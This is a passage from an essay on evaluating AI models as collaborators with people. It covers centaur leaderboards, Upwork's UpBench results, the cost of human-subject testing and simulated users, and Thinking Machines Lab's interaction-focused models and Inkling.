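| Added by the person | 2 | 25 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank A first, while a centaur leaderboard would rank B first. The lab also wants researchers to report how much one more minute of human time adds (∂f/∂L). If ten more minutes lets B's team find 88 faults instead of 85, each extra minute finds 0.3 more faults. At $10 per fault, that minute is worth $3, so an airline that pays mechanics $1 a minute would want them to spend longer on the job. This measure is closer to labor demand than any other common AI measure, but it leaves out prices and the number of aircraft that need inspecting.

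The choice of number matters if developers start to train for it. The team's score, like other joint objectives, can be high even if the person adds nothing. Rewarding what the person adds would avoid this, but a developer could then raise the score by making a model worse on its own. If B found only 40 faults alone and its team still found 85, the person would appear to add 45 instead of 25, and nobody would be better off. Reporting all the numbers makes both problems visible, but a leaderboard still needs a single measure to rank models.

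Stanford's centaur evaluations are still in preparation, but the freelance marketplace Upwork has run a similar test with real jobs. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 322 simple, fixed-price jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Expert freelancers wrote a list of requirements for each job and checked the agents' work against it. When an agent failed, it could try again with the expert's comments.

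| Model | Jobs completed alone | Jobs completed after one round of comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

These models are well behind today's. The study's design also probably overstates the human contribution. The agents did not get a second try without comments, so some of the gain may come from trying again. The comments also told each agent which requirements it had failed, and the expert then graded the new version against the same list.

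Yi and colleagues' method for deciding when a person is worth paying for is more lasting. If a job is worth V when it succeeds, a method with success rate s and cost c has an expected value of sV − c. Adding a person pays when

V > (extra cost) / (extra chance of success)

If a person's comments cost $10 and raise Claude Sonnet 4's success rate as shown in the table, paying for them makes sense only on jobs worth more than about $90. If a better model succeeds 90 percent of the time alone and 93 percent with comments, the threshold rises to $333. As AI improves, the person is worth paying only on more valuable jobs, unless the person also learns to add more.

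### Cost, noise and simulated users

Testing with people is slow and expensive, and a lab that changes its model every day can't recruit hundreds of participants each time. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose three tiers:

| Tier | Who takes part | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standalone benchmark | The AI alone | To screen for basic ability |
| Surrogate test | The AI and a simulated person | To try out changes quickly |
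| Team evaluation | The AI and real people | Before release, or to set a baseline in a new field |

They want to keep testing AI on its own. A self-driving car, for example, has to be safe by itself, even though it shares the road with human drivers.

Cost is a serious objection because people vary so much. If about half of attempts succeed, a researcher needs roughly 1,570 attempts with each of two assistants to reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points. At $50 per attempt, one comparison costs about $157,000. Detecting a 10-point difference takes only a quarter as many attempts, and having the same people use both assistants reduces the number further. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that labs share testing platforms, much as drug companies hire specialists to recruit patients for trials. As a precedent for recruiting people cheaply, they cite LMArena, a website where the public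 votes on which of two AI answers is better. But votes show what people like, which sometimes includes help that harms them.

Participants also differ in how well they use AI. A model might win a comparison because its testers happened to be better at prompting, so Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to learn to measure that skill first.

Testing models on simulated people would be cheap enough to do every day. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that current simulations leave out much of people's bias, fatigue and emotion, and would use them only for early screening. Simulations may not be reliable enough even for that, since training one assistant with a role-played user made no detectable difference to real people. A lab that screened its models with a similar simulation could discard the better one before any real person had used it.

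The proposed first test would use real problems from open-source software projects. Programmers would work alone, with an AI in real time, or by handing work back and forth with it, and the AI would also work alone. Before and after, the programmers would solve other problems without help, to show whether an assistant raises output while its users get worse at the job, as happened with the plain chatbot in the Turkish school.

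A company that already sells an assistant has the cheaper option of randomly giving customers different versions and comparing the results, which the Stanford lab also recommends. Large developers could do this now and learn how real people respond at work, but they would probably keep most of the findings to themselves.

### Companies that train for collaboration

The best-funded attempt to make collaboration a goal of training comes from Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Its essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human* argues that useful knowledge is scattered among people such as chefs and shopkeepers, who keep updating it as they work. An AI can master chess or mathematics alone because the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden, but in most jobs, the company argues, it has to keep learning from the people who do them. The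 essay criticizes the time-horizon charts METR popularized for measuring only what AI can do by itself.

Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* (2026) presents an early model trained from scratch to take in sound, video and text continuously. Most assistants wait for someone to finish a message before answering, but this one responds as the person talks or points, so that they can interrupt and correct it. The announcement also quotes another developer's report that the benefits of a leading model were "less clear" when people used it interactively. This would be expected of a model trained mainly to finish tasks alone, though slow responses could also explain it.

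In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, a general model whose weights anyone can download. It has 975 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and uses 41 billion of them at a time (Thinking Machines, *Inkling*, 2026). Customers can train it further on their own data with the company's Tinker service. The company admits that Inkling isn't the best model available, according to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026). Thinking Machines promotes Inkling for agentic coding and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning, so even a company that objects to the race for autonomy apparently needs its model to work well alone in order to sell it.

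Thinking Machines says its business gives it the right incentives because it sells customizable models and does well when its customers stay different, whereas a lab that sells one model to everybody gains by absorbing what makes each customer special. This argument is plausible for the firms that buy the model, but it doesn't necessarily extend to their employees. A company that trains Inkling on its best technicians' work keeps their know-how from its competitors and the big AI labs, but it then needs the technicians less.

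Investors seem interested. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports negotiations for at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. That valuation reflects what investors hope the company will earn, rather than current sales. Customers might also buy Inkling for reasons unrelated to collaboration, such as keeping their data in-house. There is still no good public evidence that buyers will pay more for a model because its developer trained it to work with people.

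Drago's Workshop Labs wants to give each person a model that is trained on their own data and acts only in their interests. The training could be much the same as what a company does with Inkling, but the worker would control the resulting model. A mechanic changing airlines could take along a model trained on 20 years of their own repair notes, rather than leave behind one that the airline owns.
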